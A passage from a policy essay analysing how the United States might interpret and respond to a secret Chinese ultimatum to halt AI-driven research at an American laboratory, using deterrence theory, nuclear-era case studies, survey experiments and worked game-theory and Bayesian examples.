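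This is the central idea of a strategy that RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Once both countries had weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines, neither had to launch in a hurry on an uncertain report. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to prepare defences against fast-changing military uses of AI by its adversaries. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

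Mazarr makes a related proposal called Resilient Equilibrium. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards by relying on acting first. His version combines resilience with better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. He would also have Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work.

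Mazarr's case for resilience rests partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that a country that falls slightly behind in one field can survive and catch up. If a laboratory could instead turn a short lead into lasting dominance within months, surviving the first attack would be less reassuring, since a rival could lose without being attacked. Mazarr himself says that a single sharp threshold could change leaders' calculations.

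Resilience also takes longer to build than the thirty days the ambassador has allowed. In that time the laboratory could copy its model and back up its records, but it could not build another data centre or secure a second supply of advanced chips. A government that starts only after receiving the warning will remain vulnerable until well past the deadline, and its preparations may give the sender a reason to act before the new defences are ready.

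Some senders would find a resilient project more frightening. Mueller lists reassurance, along with protection and retaliation, as a way to avert an attack. A Chinese government that feared American dominance might accept inspections or shared technology instead of sabotaging the project. But if it feared that the laboratory would lose control of its systems, it would see the spare capacity and extra copies as part of the danger, because they would also make a runaway system harder to shut down.

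## Reading the warning as a reason to speed up and hide

An American official who fully believed the ambassador's warning might still tell the laboratory to continue, but faster and in secret. The simplest reason is an objection to MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that halting would leave a state about as badly off as being sabotaged. If the state refuses to halt, the sender may be bluffing, or the attack may fail.

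Suppose the project is worth 100 to the United States. The official thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing would attack after a refusal, and a 50% chance that an attack would succeed. Refusing leaves the United States with 80 on average, and abandoning the project leaves it with nothing. Abandoning it is better only if an attack would also do more than 200 worth of other damage, for example by starting a wider conflict.

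However, a halt does much less damage to a laboratory than a missile strike, because the laboratory keeps its chips, staff and trained model and can start again later. But a halt may do more damage than covert sabotage, which might set the work back only a few weeks. Rehman and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the threat is limited sabotage, which is the threat a recipient is most likely to believe.

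Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can still push a rival towards less dangerous methods, which is a good reply if the sender asks for little. Suppose the laboratory could stop letting AIs design their successors and keep a slower programme, directed by people, that is worth 70. Complying would leave the Americans with only 10 less than the 80 they could expect from refusing, so the threat of 25 in other damage would make complying the better choice. The ambassador's demand was narrow in this way, at least on paper. But an official who thought Beijing would soon object to the slower programme too would treat its value as already lost.

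David Abecassis, in the MIRI essay on MAIM, thinks the stakes make defiance likely, because a state that expects either to dominate or be dominated will tolerate a lot of sabotage. But he also says that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment could deter them even when the odds slightly favour going ahead.

### Why comply if punishment may follow anyway

Recorded threats between states usually fail. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count them. States stronger than their targets have got what they demanded 36% of the time. These figures probably understate how well private warnings work, because a government that gives way quietly may leave no public record of the threat.

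When a threat fails, the usual explanation is that the target thought the sender was bluffing or decided it could bear the punishment. Pauly adds that the target may expect to be punished whatever it does. A threat gives someone a reason to comply only if complying makes the punishment less likely. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a sender's threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. If Beijing cut the data centre's power for an hour on the morning of the ambassador's visit, the Americans would find it easier to believe that China would attack if they refused, but also that it would attack even if they complied.

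In the first example, abandoning the project made sense only if an attack would do more than 200 in other damage. If the official thinks there is a 20% chance that China would attack even after a halt, that threshold doubles to 400. If he thinks an attack is 40% likely either way, threatening more damage won't give him a reason to halt.

Pauly gives several reasons a target might fear punishment even after complying. One is that it may face other demands from the same sender. If Beijing stopped a project at Washington's request, it would still be subject to American chip controls, and Washington could threaten it again over something else. The sender can reduce this fear by tying a particular penalty to a particular demand, so that Beijing would know which penalty it would avoid by stopping.

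The target may also face other states that have made no promise. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing from its rivals' projects. The Chinese ambassador can't promise that Russian hackers will leave the American laboratory alone. An American envoy would have a similar problem at home, because the next president could drop the promise. Pauly advises senders to show they control anyone who could spoil the bargain, but neither government could do this completely.

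Complying can also give the sender new information. If the Americans agreed to stop, they would be admitting that the work existed, and Beijing might then ask what else they were hiding. Pauly recommends that the sender reveal what it already knows, so that the target gives away less by conceding. On this view, the ambassador's mention of October, which looked like a blunder or a boast to the investigators hunting for a spy, also reassured the Americans that they would reveal little by admitting when the work had started. Beijing had to put its source at risk to offer that reassurance.

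### The next demand

A government may also refuse because it expects one concession to lead to more demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this to explain why strong states so often fail to coerce weak ones. In Sechser's model, a target that gives in gains a reputation for giving in. A challenger could compensate for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength makes it harder for the challenger to judge how much it needs to offer.

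In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think a simpler explanation is enough. The target may resist because it expects later demands whether or not it complies, so it gains nothing by giving up what it has now. It need not hope that resistance will deter those demands.

They tested the effects of power and past restraint in a March 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans, chosen to represent the country. Respondents advised the US government on an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that Washington recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China's leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened unspecified "active measures" if it did not, so his message was rather like the ambassador's. The researchers varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam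 or had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents who read that China had kept its agreement were about 13% less willing to resist, and they believed the threat just as much as the others. Describing China as stronger made respondents trust its promise less, but it increased their belief in the threat by about twice as much, so overall they became less willing to resist.

The result for restraint supports Pauly, but the result for power counts against the view that greater strength usually makes threats less effective. Cebul and colleagues point out that their respondents began unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so extra power could still frighten them. A target that already believed the threat might respond to extra power mainly by trusting the sender less.

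Each government has a record that would make the other cautious. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had repeatedly sought assurances from Washington that it would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that helped rebels overthrow him. Chinese officials would be unlikely to forget this. American officials would remember that Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and that American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Neither example shows what either government would do about an AI project, but the experiment suggests that remembering a single case can change how people respond to a threat.

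### Proving that the work has stopped

The ambassador asked the Americans to show that they had stopped, but a country that lets foreign inspectors into a data centre also lets in people who could help attack it. The inspectors would learn where the power enters, how the cooling works and which machines matter most. They might also find a way to steal the model.

Iraq had the same worry when United Nations inspectors searched for its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained that however much Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after the chief inspector reported that Iraq was not cooperating. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi communications. Iraq had deceived the inspectors,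 but its fear of them was also reasonable.

An AI inspector would need to see more than a weapons inspector does. To confirm that AIs are not designing their successors, the inspector would have to examine the instructions the laboratory gives its agents and the results they produce. These are among the laboratory's most valuable secrets, and a rival could use them to catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja have more hope for technical checks, such as devices that confirm where chips are and AI systems that help inspect data centres. An automated inspector could in principle read the laboratory's records on site and report only whether the work had broken the agreed rule. Both countries would first have to trust the inspecting system, but they could not build and test one together in thirty days.

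Abecassis argues that the plan to use threats to obtain inspections is circular. A state is supposed to threaten sabotage when a rival crosses a line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it. To avoid this problem, he says, the state would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI work, which looks much more like blackmail.

In the meantime, the most convincing way to prove a halt would be to shut down the whole data centre. Satellite images and power company records could confirm the shutdown without revealing any secrets. But the laboratory would also have to stop serving its customers from the site, so this halt would be far more disruptive than the one the ambassador asked for. If the laboratory stopped only the forbidden research, it might get no credit for doing so, which gives it less reason to stop.

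### Whether threats provoke defiance

People may resist a threat out of resentment as well as calculation. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser lists offended national honour among the reasons scholars give for thinking that compellence is harder than deterrence.

Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to reassert one's freedom when somebody tries to take away a choice. The political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman tested it in survey experiments about international disputes. They compared people's responses to coercive threats with their responses to situations that were meant to offer the same costs and benefits without coercion. Participants backed down less often when they faced a threat, which suggests that coercion itself had made them more stubborn.

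Reactance doesn't always prevent persuasion. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a review of health messages, combined 35 studies of 10,658 people after earlier research had given inconsistent results about how much reactance matters. A smoker who resents a stern leaflet is also in a very different position from a president who receives an ambassador. The experiments on international threats are closer to this case, but they use imaginary disputes.

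In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) studied how people react to actual harm. They told an online sample of Americans about a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea. Among those who read that China had attacked, 64% were willing to use military force to support American claims, compared with 40% of those who read a version without an attack. The first group also accepted higher economic losses, more military deaths and a greater risk of war.

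An attack might have changed people's minds by showing that China was more aggressive than they had thought. To rule this out, the researchers described another encounter in which the two aircraft flew dangerously close together. In one version they narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. Respondents drew much the same conclusions about China's intentions from both versions, but those who read about the death wanted a stronger response. When the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol that served the same policy, respondents became no more determined than those who had read about no death. It therefore seems to have mattered that China was putting pressure on the United States when the pilot died.

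These results are strong evidence against using sabotage to send a message, especially sabotage that kills someone. They apply much less to the ambassador's visit, since nobody died and the public didn't know. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the danger of provocation may help explain why states often make demands in private first. An experiment by Gottfried and Trager supports this. *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion* (McManus, 2024) reports that, in the experiment, aggressive language from an adversary made it more politically damaging for American leaders to concede. A leader who is threatened in private can avoid that damage until someone leaks the threat. Chinese leaders would face some of the same pressure, because Chinese citizens also expect their government to respond to foreign acts they see as provocations.

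All these experiments studied ordinary people, mostly Americans. Cebul and colleagues point to research that finds experienced decision-makers more patient than the public, better at thinking several moves ahead and less inclined to gamble when they are losing. Such people are therefore more likely to ask what a sender will do after they comply, so their public sample may understate how much assurances matter to decision-makers. By the same reasoning, it may overstate how much anger matters.

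Officials can get angry too, though, and their jobs can give them other reasons to resist. A national security adviser who recommended yielding to a secret Chinese demand would have to consider how that advice would look if it became public. The head of a laboratory might have spent ten years and many billions of dollars on the project. Survey respondents have no career or company to lose, so the experiments can't measure how officials and laboratory heads would react.

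### Iraq, Israel and Taiwan

Some recipients of warnings about their nuclear work became more determined, hid the work or gave it up. Iraq is the best-known example of defiance. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources to reconstruct the nuclear programme, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. After the attack Saddam Hussein started one in secret. It had to rely on enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult method, but by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Foreign intelligence services had missed much of the work.

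Israel attacked without an ultimatum, so Iraq never had the chance to comply, though it had already had hints. In April 1979 saboteurs damaged parts for the reactor in a French warehouse, and in June 1980 an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq was murdered in his Paris hotel room. Many people blamed Israel for both. These acts resemble the early sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja think could show a rival it had crossed a line. Iraq repaired the damage and carried on with the reactor. Some analysts still think the 1981 raid was worthwhile because it set Iraq back by years, and nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

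Israel had itself received a private warning in 1963. It was building a reactor at Dimona, again with French help, and President Kennedy suspected the reactor was for weapons. In May he wrote to Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. Ben-Gurion resigned in June, and in July Kennedy repeated the warning to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. Kennedy wanted American scientists to visit the site twice a year.

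Eshkol agreed to visits but avoided committing to that schedule. American scientists went to Dimona about once a year from 1964 to 1969, and their hosts decided what they saw. The scientists found no evidence of weapons work, because Israel hid an underground plant for separating plutonium. By the war of June 1967, Israel had probably assembled its first crude nuclear devices. It had allowed roughly the visits Kennedy asked for while keeping the programme that worried him. Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 also helped Israel, since President Johnson did not press as hard.

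Taiwan gave way, though the United States had to press it more than once. In September 1976, under American pressure, its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would not separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The following year Washington demanded that Taiwan dismantle the relevant equipment and change how it ran its research reactor, and Taiwan complied. But in the 1980s its scientists secretly began building another plutonium separation plant. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was a CIA informant. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor for good. Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, agreed within weeks.

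Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, protection from China and fuel for its nuclear power stations. Losing American support could have hurt it far more than a bomb would have helped, and the argument of Rehman and colleagues does not apply in that situation. Washington could also offer a believable assurance, because it already had good reasons to keep Taiwan safe. Israel also valued American support but depended on it less in 1963, and withdrawing it would have hurt Kennedy politically at home.

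Dependence does not explain everything, since Taiwan also depended on the United States in the 1980s and still tried to hide its work. It gave up the second time because the Americans had an informant inside the institute, whereas at Dimona they had only guided tours. A recipient that depends heavily on the sender may agree to stop, but the sender needs good intelligence to know whether it has. India, which hid its test preparations better after 1995, was neither very dependent on Washington nor watched as closely.

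Neither Washington nor Beijing protects the other, so a warning between them about AI would lack the leverage that worked on Taiwan. But each supplies things the other needs. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers require, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them. A threat to cut off supplies would be easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data centre, and China could lift the restriction if the laboratory stopped the project. The United States has similar leverage through advanced chips but has already used much of it.

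### When hurrying pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated AGI programme. The accelerated programme is faster because it gives less attention to reducing risks. Only one country gets AGI first, and it gains more than the other. When the advantage of being first exceeds the risks that leaders see in accelerating, both countries accelerate. When the risks look larger than the advantage, cooperation becomes more stable, but the two countries may still race.

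A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser 40. If only one country hurries, it always wins; otherwise each has an even chance. A hurried AGI also does harm worth 20, on average, to each country. If both are careful, each can expect 70. If one hurries while the other is careful, the first can expect 80 and the second only 20. If both hurry, each can expect 50. Each country therefore does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were careful.

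If the harm from a hurried AGI is 40 instead of 20, a country's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival is careful, the country gets 70 by being careful and 60 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, it gets nothing by being careful and 30 by hurrying. It should therefore hurry if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to be hurrying.

The ambassador's warning could push the Americans past that point. Suppose they had put the chance of a secret, accelerated Chinese programme at 15%. China might well be trying to protect such a programme if its ambassador demands an American halt but says nothing about China's own work. If the visit raises the American estimate to 35%, the Americans should now hurry, even if they had been content to be careful before. Beijing would then have caused the race it was trying to stop, even if it had no accelerated programme.

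Evidence of danger would have the opposite effect. If the ambassador persuaded the Americans that a hurried AGI would do harm worth 60 to each country, they should race only if they put the chance that China was hurrying above 50%, so an estimate of 35% would no longer justify racing. A sender that really fears an accident therefore has another reason to show its evidence and its own restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related criticism of people who treat the race as unavoidable. They accept that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race, but they doubt that either side can be certain of that and argue that each country's choices affect the other's. If the Americans sped up after the ambassador's visit, they would make a Chinese race more likely, so they can't treat their 35% estimate as fixed.

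Root is less hopeful. Game theorists often find that rivals cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later for cheating. In Root's model, repetition makes the competition between the United States and China worse, plausibly because a country that gains a lead in one round starts the next round stronger, and its rival may never get a chance to punish it. A model with two countries and a few choices can show that a warning might start a race, but not how likely that is.

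### What hurrying and hiding would involve

A laboratory could beat a thirty-day deadline by speeding up only if it had nearly finished. If it had six months of work left and went 25% faster, it would need just under five months and miss the deadline by almost four. Speeding up makes more sense for a laboratory that thinks the deadline is a bluff, or that expects sabotage to delay its work repeatedly and wants to be as far ahead as possible before the sabotage starts.

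Getting more chips and electricity would take too long. A large data centre may need years to get a new grid connection, and a Chinese laboratory would also have to find chips that American rules prevent it from buying. The quickest way to speed up is to move chips from other work. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers, 30,000 do research and 10,000 test its models for safety. Ending the safety tests would give the researchers a third more chips, while taking half the chips that serve customers would double their supply. But the laboratory has contracts with its customers and may have none that require the safety tests.

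Satellite images would show no change, because the site would use about as much electricity as before. Customers might notice slower service or higher prices. Nobody outside would notice if the laboratory gave a new model two days of safety testing instead of two weeks. If Beijing had sent its warning because it feared that the laboratory would lose control of its systems, the warning would have made that loss of control more likely, and Beijing would be unable to tell.

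Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster if it says nothing. A warning would cut this to 2% if the laboratory complied and raise it to 15% if the laboratory hid its work and hurried. Beijing should send the warning only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above about 38%. The success rates that Pauly reports are all lower. They cover many kinds of threats, most very different from this one, but a sender would need a reason to expect better.

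The model is the easiest thing to hide. A laboratory can keep its best system for its own researchers and sell an older one. It would lose some income, and outsiders would lose the chance to find faults its staff had missed. It could also stop publishing reports on how much of its research AI agents do. Those reports are among the few good sources a foreign government can consult without spying. Chinese laboratories that release their models openly would give up more, because free models help them win users abroad.

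Hiding the computing is much harder, because frontier data centres are difficult to bury. A laboratory could spread its work over many smaller sites, but the chips that train a single large model have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow the training down. AI agents that do research are easier to disperse, because thousands of copies can work on separate problems in different buildings. The recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter may therefore be easier to hide than the training run that precedes it, although the agents would still need a lot of computing to test their ideas.

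Secrecy would slow the work in other ways. Researchers who can't discuss a project with colleagues repeat mistakes those colleagues have already made, and new staff need security checks before they can start. Hurrying and hiding therefore conflict to some extent, and a laboratory under pressure would have to decide which mattered more. A laboratory that hid its work from Beijing might also hide it from American regulators and from employees who might have objected.

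The sender then has to interpret what the laboratory does. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival hardens its projects anyway and refuses to negotiate, they would treat this as ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. Mazarr, however, recommends resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry. If an American laboratory followed his advice in the month after the ambassador's visit, a Chinese official who agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja would see a bid for dominance. If Beijing took the same advice, Washington would struggle to get the better intelligence that Mazarr also wants.

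The Cold War powers partly solved this problem by protecting their weapons in ways that still let the other side count them. They put missiles in concrete silos that satellites could photograph, and in 1972 they agreed not to conceal them in ways that would prevent the other side from checking the limits on their numbers. A laboratory could likewise guard its model against theft, build a second power supply and leave its data centres in plain view. Beijing would then know that the laboratory had not moved its chips to a secret site. But the ambassador's complaint was about what the chips were doing, and Beijing would still not know that.

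## How the recipient weighs one reading against another

Thirty days after the ambassador's visit, the American official will probably still not know whether the warning was a bluff, so Washington has to choose a response while several readings remain possible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new information arrives, gives a consistent way to weigh those readings. A case with invented numbers shows how it works.

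Suppose that before the visit the official thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing would never attack, whatever the laboratory did, so any threat it made would be a bluff. There is a 30% chance that it would strike only if the Americans ignored a warning, and a 10% chance that it would strike regardless. The official also estimates how often each kind of government would send a warning with evidence, meaning details that prove access to the project, like the ambassador's mention of October. A bluffer would send a warning with evidence 20% of the time and one without evidence 50% of the time, and would otherwise say nothing. A government that would strike if ignored wants the Americans to believe it, so it would send evidence 60% of the time and a bare warning 30% of the time. One that would strike regardless values surprise, so it would send evidence only 10% of the time and a bare warning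 20% of the time.

In 1,000 such situations, Beijing would be a bluffer in 600, would strike if ignored in 300, and would strike regardless in 100. A warning with evidence would come from 120 of the bluffers, 180 of the governments that strike if ignored, and 10 of those that strike regardless. For an official who receives such a warning, the chance of an attack if the work continues is therefore 190 out of 310, or 61%, up from 40% before the visit. After a bare warning, the chance is 110 out of 410, or 27%. A bare warning should make the official less worried than silence would, because bluffers are the most likely to send one.

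The official then needs to put values on the outcomes, for example 100 for finishing the project, −60 for an attack that stops it, and 0 for halting. The laboratory can also hide the work and carry on, which subtracts 15 from the value of the outcome and which Beijing would treat as a refusal. Hiding defeats one strike in five if Beijing has shown no evidence, but half of them if it has, because the laboratory then knows what Beijing can see, much as India did after the Americans showed it their satellite photographs of Pokhran.

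With evidence, continuing openly is worth 39% of 100 minus 61% of 60, or about 2. If the laboratory hides, a strike succeeds only 31% of the time, so hiding is worth 69 minus 18, minus a penalty of 15 for hiding, or 36. Halting still leaves a 3% chance of an attack, so it is worth −2.

| | Warning without evidence | Warning with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if the work continues | 27% | 61% |
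| Value of continuing openly | 57 | 2 |
| Value of hiding and continuing | 51 | 36 |
| Value of halting | −3 | −2 |

The evidence largely rules out a bluff, so continuing openly loses nearly all its appeal. But the laboratory still doesn't halt, because halting is worth about the same in both columns. Its value never depended on whether the sender was bluffing. Instead of ignoring Beijing, the Americans now hide the project from it, which may be even worse for Beijing.

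An official who is unsure which reading is right has an obvious reason to prefer hiding, because it turns out tolerably under all of them. Once Beijing has shown evidence, hiding is worth 85 if Beijing is bluffing, compared with 100 for continuing openly. If Beijing attacks, hiding is worth 5 on average, compared with −60 for continuing openly. Halting is worth 0 at best.

### What it would take for halting to win

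Beijing could add an inducement that the Americans would receive only if they halted. After a warning with evidence, the inducement would have to be worth about 38 to them, more than a third of the value of finishing the project. After a bare warning, it would have to be worth 60. Evidence therefore helps Beijing by reducing the inducement it would have to offer.

The evidence would help far more if it did not also teach the laboratory how to hide. If hiding still defeated only one strike in five after the laboratory saw the evidence, hiding would be worth 7 instead of 36, and an inducement of about 8.5 would be enough. More than three-quarters of the inducement is needed because the laboratory learns what Beijing can see. If hiding worked only one time in ten, it would be worth less than continuing openly, and an inducement of 4 would be enough.

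The official's starting beliefs affect the final choice less than one might expect. If the official swaps the first two probabilities, and thinks Beijing 30% likely to be a bluffer and 60% likely to strike if ignored, then after a warning with evidence, continuing openly is worth −38, halting −1 and hiding 16. Even a bare warning now leads to hiding, which is worth 12 against 9 for continuing openly. Even if the official is certain that Beijing will strike if, and only if, the work continues, halting is worth 0 and hiding 5. With these payoffs, no warning, however credible, will produce a halt unless Beijing offers something in return or hiding works less often.

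The payoffs could be wrong, and the most doubtful is the 100 for finishing. The official would lower that number if shown proof that the project is dangerous, but not if shown proof that Beijing has access to it. If the official came to think that finishing was worth less than about 45, halting would be the best choice even without an inducement.

### A warning that Putin called blackmail

Real officials rarely write their opinions as percentages, and sometimes they don't seem to weigh a message at all. On 6 March 2024 the United States privately warned Russia that the Islamic State was planning an attack in Moscow. The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024) reports that the CIA's Moscow station named the branch responsible, ISIS-K. The Washington Post reported that April that the United States had also named a possible target, the Crocus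 City Hall concert venue. Warnings to an adversary are not usually this detailed. The next day the American embassy publicly advised US citizens in Moscow to avoid large gatherings for 48 hours.

On 19 March President Vladimir Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail" and an attempt to "intimidate and destabilize our society". Three days later gunmen stormed Crocus City Hall and killed more than 140 people.

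The American message was a safety alert. Washington demanded nothing and had little to gain from deceiving Moscow, yet Putin took it as coercion. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), offers an explanation. Decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. Putin had publicly thanked the Americans for tips that helped to prevent attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. By 2024 he was fighting a war in Ukraine against an army that Washington supplied, and he saw a similar warning as an attack on Russian morale.

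However, Russia's security service, the FSB, may have taken the private warning seriously for a while, and Putin may have been judging only the public one. According to one American official, the private message also mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue, and the day after receiving it the FSB announced that it had prevented such an attack. A teenager who worked in the Crocus cloakroom said the staff had received instructions and that security checks had become stricter, with trained dogs. The Hill's *Putin dismissed US warnings of extremist attacks in Moscow* (2024) quotes Putin complaining about "provocative statements" by "official Western structures", which fits the embassy's public alert better than a message between intelligence services. RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall* (2024) reports that his spokesman later said the presidential administration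 had not known of the private warning. The spokesman had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

Distrust of Washington may not explain the failure either. Iran, which is friendly with Russia, reportedly warned Moscow of an attack as well, and the concert hall attack still happened. The episode is good evidence of how a hostile leader may talk about a warning, but weaker evidence of how much his government believes it. Similarly, if Chinese officials hinted at the ambassador's complaint in public, the US president might denounce the public version while the national security adviser was still studying the private one.

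### What shifts a reader

The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said afterwards that the American information had been "too general", while the US ambassador called it "concrete, timely, and credible". Jervis argues that people who have spent a long time on a decision tend to overrate how clear their message about it will be, because they know what to look for. On 27 November 1941 Washington told General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short had been worrying about saboteurs and took the phrase to mean sabotage. The ambassador's phrase "measures of its own" is at least as vague, and an American counter-intelligence officer and an air force general would probably read different measures into it.

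More specific wording would help, but the effect depends on which details the sender gives. Details about the laboratory strengthen the penetration reading and weaken the bluff reading, but they also create the hiding problem. If Beijing instead specified which work must stop and what proof it would accept, the recipient would have less reason to read the warning as a last step before an attack, and Beijing would put no source at risk.

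A deadline, by contrast, strengthens the last-step reading and weakens the bluff reading, because it fixes the day on which everyone will find out whether the sender meant it, and bluffers have reason to avoid such a day. If the day passes without an attack, the effect reverses. The attack on Crocus City Hall came almost two weeks after the 48 hours in the embassy's warning had run out. Some American officials speculated to The Washington Post that the Russian services had seen nothing happen and let their guard down. Washington could easily make the same mistake if Beijing set a deadline of four weeks and its saboteurs needed six. Beijing could instead tie the deadline to an event, such as the start of the laboratory's next training run, so that no passing date would discredit the warning. But the Americans would then wonder how Beijing expected to know when the run began, which would strengthen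 the penetration reading.

An offer weakens the last-step reading, and it also weakens the suspicion of a ploy if the sender offers to give up the same work itself. It is the only feature of the warning that directly raises the value of halting. But it may slightly strengthen the bluff reading, since a recipient could ask why a government that was ready to attack would offer anything in exchange for a halt.

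The larger difficulty is that recipients discount offers. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents saw the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Officials may weigh the two more evenly than the public does, but if they believed only half of what Beijing promised, it would have to offer an inducement worth about 76 for them to value it at 38. Beijing would probably persuade them more by delivering part of the inducement before the Americans halted than by offering a larger one.

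An action taken alongside the warning can do more than words to make it look less like a bluff, if the action costs the sender enough. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) distinguishes threats by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does next. A state sinks a cost if it bears it now whatever happens later, and ties its hands if it will bear a cost only for backing down. It can also commit itself to a cost spread over instalments, or incur one now that it can recover by carrying out the threat. China would incur something like a recoverable cost if it spent money moving its companies' data out of American data centres, since the money would be wasted unless an attack followed. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but only the recoverable kind did when the cost was low.

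That finding seems to conflict with *Quick on the Draw*, where a small mobilisation was enough, but the two studies may measure different things. A small aggressive step can convince people that a government is hostile without convincing them that it will carry out a particular threat, and the American official needs to judge both.

Suppose a government that means to attack is three times as likely as a bluffing one to cut the data centre's power on the morning of the visit. In the worked example, a power cut would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 61% to 83%. Continuing openly would then be worth −32, while hiding would still be worth 19 and halting −3. The power cut strengthens the last-step reading, and also the penetration reading if the saboteurs needed inside access. It also undermines any assurance that Beijing would leave a compliant laboratory alone.

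Some of the actions recipients notice will not be signals. According to Jervis, governments tend to see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively, and each government assumed the other's agents were following orders. If a Chinese criminal gang happened to hack the laboratory in the week of the ambassador's visit, few people in Washington would believe it was a coincidence.

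A record of empty warnings should also strengthen the bluff reading, and a record of warnings carried out should strengthen the last-step reading. Political scientists disagree about how much leaders use such records, a dispute Framel (2023) summarises in *Assessing Credibility*. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and later Daryl Press argued that the interests at stake in the present crisis outweigh what a state did in earlier ones. Danielle Lupton studied documents from much the same period of the Cold War as Press and found that leaders did acquire reputations with one another, and interpreted new information in light of them. The question is partly moot for AI, since neither government has a public record of carrying out or abandoning such warnings. An American official would have to rely on past warnings about Taiwan or trade, where the interests are different.

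The spacing of warnings may matter too. Jervis suggests that people can keep their beliefs when contradictory information arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each small piece, but may have to reconsider if it arrives all at once. An official who had received a mild hint every few months could treat the ambassador's visit as just another hint. A sender that wants to convince the rival it isn't bluffing should therefore present its whole case at once, although this puts more of its sources at risk.

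### Why readers depart from the arithmetic

An official applying Bayes' rule carefully would estimate the chance that Beijing would attack separately from the project's value, because the first does not depend on the second. People tend to mix such judgments. In late 1939 Finland's leaders had to decide whether to give the Soviet Union a military base. Jervis notes that the Finns who thought a concession would have grave consequences also thought Moscow would drop its demand if Finland stood firm. Those who thought a concession would do little harm expected Moscow to fight. The two beliefs in each pair are not logically connected, but holding both made the choice easier, because nobody had to weigh a terrible concession against a terrible war. The second group was probably right on both points, and the Soviet Union invaded that November.

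Officials in Washington would be tempted to make the same pairing. Those who think the project is vital to American security would be inclined to call the ambassador's threat a bluff, and those who already worry about the project would find him convincing. Both groups could say they had based their reading only on the evidence.

Jervis thinks such reading can be rational. Any sensible person uses what they already know to interpret new facts, and a government that revised its view of China with every message would make policy badly. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his own hypothesis rather than studying it with an open mind. Neville Chamberlain did the same, but Churchill's hypothesis happened to be right. Still, Jervis thinks people more often hold on to a view too long than give it up too soon.

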